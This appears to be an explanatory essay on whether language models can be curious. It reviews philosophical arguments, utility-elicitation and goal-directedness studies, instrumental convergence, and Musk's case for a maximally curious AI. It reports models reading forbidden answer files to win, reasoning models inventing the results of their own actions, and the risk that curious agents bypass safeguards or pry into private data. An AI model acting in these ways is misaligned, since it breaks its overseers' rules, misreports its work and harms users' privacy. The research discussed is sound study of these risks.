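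An interpretationist would call a model curious if "it wants to know" explained its behaviour better than the alternatives, which so far it rarely does. When GPT-6 Astra put off a planned experiment to find out why a ball had started moving, curiosity was a good explanation. But the researchers had told it to explore freely and report what it learned, so a wish to follow instructions explains the episode too. That wish also explains why models work hard at tasks with nothing to discover. Curiosity is a poor explanation for the behaviour of agents that list a command called "solution" and never look at it.

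Interpretationism can also lead us to attribute desires too readily. Nahum and colleagues told models that completing a task would earn them $1,000, and the models became more likely to choose that task. We could predict this choice by assuming that the models want the money, but they have no way to receive or spend it. A better explanation is that they learned from human writing how people respond to such offers. The researchers conclude only that models behave as if they have motivation.

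The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, whether a language model has internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions in several theories of representation, but they leave the question about dispositions open.

On this account, a curious model would need an internal state that represents a gap in its knowledge and leads it to close that gap. Pan and colleagues found some evidence of such a representation in Llama 3.1 70B, where a feature tracked uncertainty, but their experiment couldn't show that the feature worked as a desire to learn.

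*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* gives criteria for treating an internal state as a belief, and two of them could also apply to desires. The state should occur across different domains, and it should typically help produce the system's behaviour. A state that led a model to open files but played no part when it asked about a stranger's day would be a weak candidate for general curiosity.

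One sceptical argument, from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, is that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intention, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, a chatbot that writes "What made you leave?" hasn't really asked anything. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people ask questions because they want to know something and think the listener may be able to tell them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is harder to apply to an agent that opens a file, because the agent can get information that way without meaning anything by a sentence.

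Another sceptical argument is that if a model asks questions because its training data was full of people's questions, we need not suppose that it wants answers. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines debunking arguments of this kind and concludes that they weaken the case for minds in language models without refuting it. The training explanation removes one reason to believe that a model wants answers, since the model would sound curious either way, but it doesn't show that training produced no such desire.

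Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states. Their example is a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a single run is consistent with all three. If the maze has no cheese, random wandering and a determined search are equally good strategies, so an observer can't tell from the mouse's behaviour whether it was looking for cheese.

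Both problems affect research on curiosity. An agent that reads every log may want to find out why the site crashed, reduce its uncertainty in general, or be able to say that it read everything. A curious agent may also have no way to show its curiosity if its environment contains nothing new. Szeider's agents, which had no files or web access, were close to that position.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal description fits a system. Experiments can still be useful, because descriptions that fit equally well in one situation can predict different behaviour in another. For example, if the agent skips the logs once someone has told it the cause of the crash, it probably wasn't trying to read everything. As with experiments on mice, these experiments won't eliminate every rival description.

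### Utilities from forced choices

Some researchers try to measure a model's values by asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer, in both orders, and fitted a utility to each outcome:

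probability of preferring x to y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.4 and both variances are 0.5 (invented figures), the model should prefer x in about 73% of choices.

The fit improved as models grew. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple probes to predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, with more success in larger models. They argue that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

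One of their experiments tested whether models value some states only as means to others. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states that could lead to a good or a bad final state. If a model values a starting state only as a means, its utility should depend on the value of each final state and the chance of reaching it. For example, if the good final state is worth 10 points and the bad one nothing, a starting state with a 70% chance of the good one should be worth 7, and one with a 20% chance should be worth 2. Larger models came closer to this pattern, but it disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

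Nobody seems to have used this method to test curiosity, but it would be easy to adapt. Researchers could have a model rate two starting states, "you know why the site crashed" and "you don't know", each with a 70% chance of ending with a working site. A model that values the knowledge only as a means to a working site should rate both at 7. If a model rated the first at 9, the extra 2 points would suggest that it values knowing in itself.

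Mazeika and colleagues' studies of particular values cover politics, human lives, money over time, power, self-propagation and changes to the model's own values, but not curiosity. To study power, they scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and checked whether the scores correlated with the model's utilities. An easy first test of curiosity would be to score the same 500 outcomes by how much the model would learn. The test would need to separate knowledge from power, because many outcomes provide both.

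These utilities come from preferences that a model states without having to give anything up. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But these answers are also about imagined situations, and models' descriptions of themselves have often been poor guides to what they do. Mazeika and colleagues think larger models' utilities probably resemble one another because the models share training data. That explanation would fit whether the utilities reflect learned opinions or desires.

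### How hard models pursue a goal

A different measure asks how fully a model uses its abilities to reach a goal that someone has given it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In an invented example, random choices build a tower 15 cm high, and a model is able to build one of 18 cm. If it builds one of 17 cm, it scores 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm possible above random. A weak model that uses its full ability therefore scores 1, which is higher than the score of a strong model that uses only part of its ability.

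The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025 in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block was typically off by 10% of its height, and the model could measure as often as it liked. To estimate the model's ability, they separately asked it to work out the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it judged every block that accurately.

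Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, although no block was taller than that.

Everitt and colleagues found that models worked harder to find a height when asked for the height itself than when they needed it for something else. The study compares information as an end with information as a means, but neither version measures curiosity, because the researchers tested only goals stated in the prompt.

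A competing goal might explain the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would discourage them from measuring the same block a fifth time. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which is some evidence that goal-directedness depends on the model as well as the situation.

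A high number of measurements might also make a model look determined when it is only stuck, since weaker models sometimes kept repeating the same action. The experimenters also tried models with extended reasoning, the leading kind today, but the scores don't cover them because they often invented the results of their own actions.

### A key without a door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both a model's behaviour and its internals. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a grid to a goal square. In some grids, it needed a key to open a door on the way, and it reached the goal every time. In others, the researchers kept the key but removed the door.

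The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Of its wrong moves, 75% were towards the key. In a third set of grids, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An even split would be 50%, but the model might favour one side of the grid regardless of the key. The main results don't include how often it took the same route when the key was absent.

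The model gained no information by picking up the key, since the prompt had explained what it was and the whole grid was visible. So the detour isn't good evidence of curiosity, even though the model didn't need the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it was pursuing a means to a goal that no longer existed, and an agent could read useless logs for the same reason.

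The researchers also trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed map was imprecise, but it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the reconstructed map. Many apparent lapses may therefore have come from mistaken beliefs about the grid rather than a weak goal, though some wrong moves will also look right on an inaccurate map by chance.

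The same caution applies to incurious behaviour. An agent that ignores a log may have no interest in it, or may wrongly believe that it contains nothing new. Reading the model's beliefs from its internal activity could help distinguish these explanations, but researchers haven't yet shown that the beliefs they read this way cause the model's actions. Altering the activity in a single layer didn't reliably change what the model did.

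Arghal and colleagues left exploration out of their study. In trial runs with parts of the grid hidden, gpt-oss-20b bumped into walls and retraced its steps, and even GPT-5.1 headed for dead ends it had already seen. They switched to fully visible grids so that poor exploration wouldn't be mistaken for a weak goal. Their study therefore doesn't measure whether a model seeks information for its own sake, and neither do the two from 2025.

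### Almost any goal needs information

An AI system can seek information without being curious. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that systems with very different goals would tend to develop some of the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues similarly that systems would tend to seek better knowledge and reasoning, because these help with nearly any goal. Everitt and colleagues describe such shared subgoals as a key part of many accounts of how AI could become dangerous.

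The argument rests on a simple calculation:

value of information = average result of choosing after looking − result of the best choice without looking

Suppose the website has a 60% chance of having run out of memory and a 40% chance of having a faulty update. The agent can make one repair, which works only if it matches the cause. Without the logs, it should assume a memory problem, and it succeeds 60% of the time. If the logs always show the cause, reading them raises its chance of success to 100%, a gain of 40 percentage points. An agent whose only goal is the repair should therefore read them unless the drawbacks of doing so outweigh that gain.

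By the same calculation, reading the logs is worth nothing if restarting the server fixes either fault. Bostrom also qualifies the argument in this way, noting that knowledge takes time and effort and that some of it won't improve any decision the agent has to make. An agent with a narrow task should therefore stop investigating at some point, but a goal such as "make sure the site never crashes again" has no obvious stopping point, because there is always something else to check.

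In the tests with blocks, models from early 2025 often gathered less information than they needed for their goal. That offers little reassurance, because by late 2026 the best models explored well enough to beat a typical person at unfamiliar games. An agent's search may matter more for safety than its motive, since an agent that reads private emails to win a contract does the same damage as one that reads them out of interest.

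### Would more curiosity make models dangerous?

Wang and colleagues warn that strengthening a model's drive to seek information or thrills could lead it to bypass its safeguards in pursuit of new or forbidden information. They also worry that a more socially curious model might ask intrusive questions and violate users' privacy. They give no experimental evidence for either warning, and they don't report whether the models they trained to question themselves refused fewer harmful requests or asked for more personal details.

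The warning is plausible for a model that seeks information for its own sake. Suppose the server in the website example also stores customers' addresses, which have nothing to do with the crash. Unlike an agent that only wants to repair the site, a curious one has a reason to read them, and making the repair easier wouldn't remove that reason.

There is better evidence that models break rules to get useful information. In Roth and colleagues' tests, models read hidden answer files less often when explicitly forbidden to, but they still sometimes did. Those files helped the models win, so the result supports the concern that models will seek information as a means to other goals. To test Wang and colleagues' warning, researchers could give models a task alongside a banned file that is irrelevant to it, then compare how often they open the file before and after curiosity training.

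A lack of curiosity can be dangerous too. An agent that doesn't investigate an unexpected warning may delete the wrong database. Developers could try to encourage checks relevant to the task or to possible harm and discourage searches through private material, rather than making a model more or less curious in general.

### Musk's case for a maximally curious AI

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity could make a very powerful AI safe. In an April 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson, he said an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. When he introduced his company xAI that July, he said a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. He preferred this to programming an AI with a morality, which raises the question of whose morality to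 use.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that year in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan*. He sympathised with the dislike of imposing one group's morality, but argued that developers don't know how to give an AI a chosen goal reliably, and that curiosity would be a bad goal even if they did. He pointed out that fruit flies seldom benefit from scientists' curiosity about them. A curious AI might also finish studying human happiness and move on to something else, or learn more from experimenting on people than from leaving them alone.

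Musk's argument is strongest as a reason against destroying something irreplaceable. A curious agent that wiped out humanity would lose a source of information that it might later have new questions about. This gives it a reason to keep some people, or perhaps detailed records of them, but little reason to keep many people or ensure that they live well.

How a curious AI would treat people also depends on what kind of curiosity it has. If it seeks learning progress, people are valuable to it only while it is getting better at predicting them, and only if it couldn't learn faster elsewhere. If it seeks novelty, it may prefer a strange new society to a peaceful one it already understands. If it wants to close gaps in its knowledge, it may want to know things people would rather keep private. None of these motives includes concern for the people it studies, so that concern would have to come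 from another goal.

No direct evidence supports Musk's prediction or Alexander's. Both concern an AI far more powerful than any researchers have tested, with a drive that no experiment has established in a language model. Engländer and colleagues' failed attempts to make agents more curious give some indirect support to Alexander's point about training.
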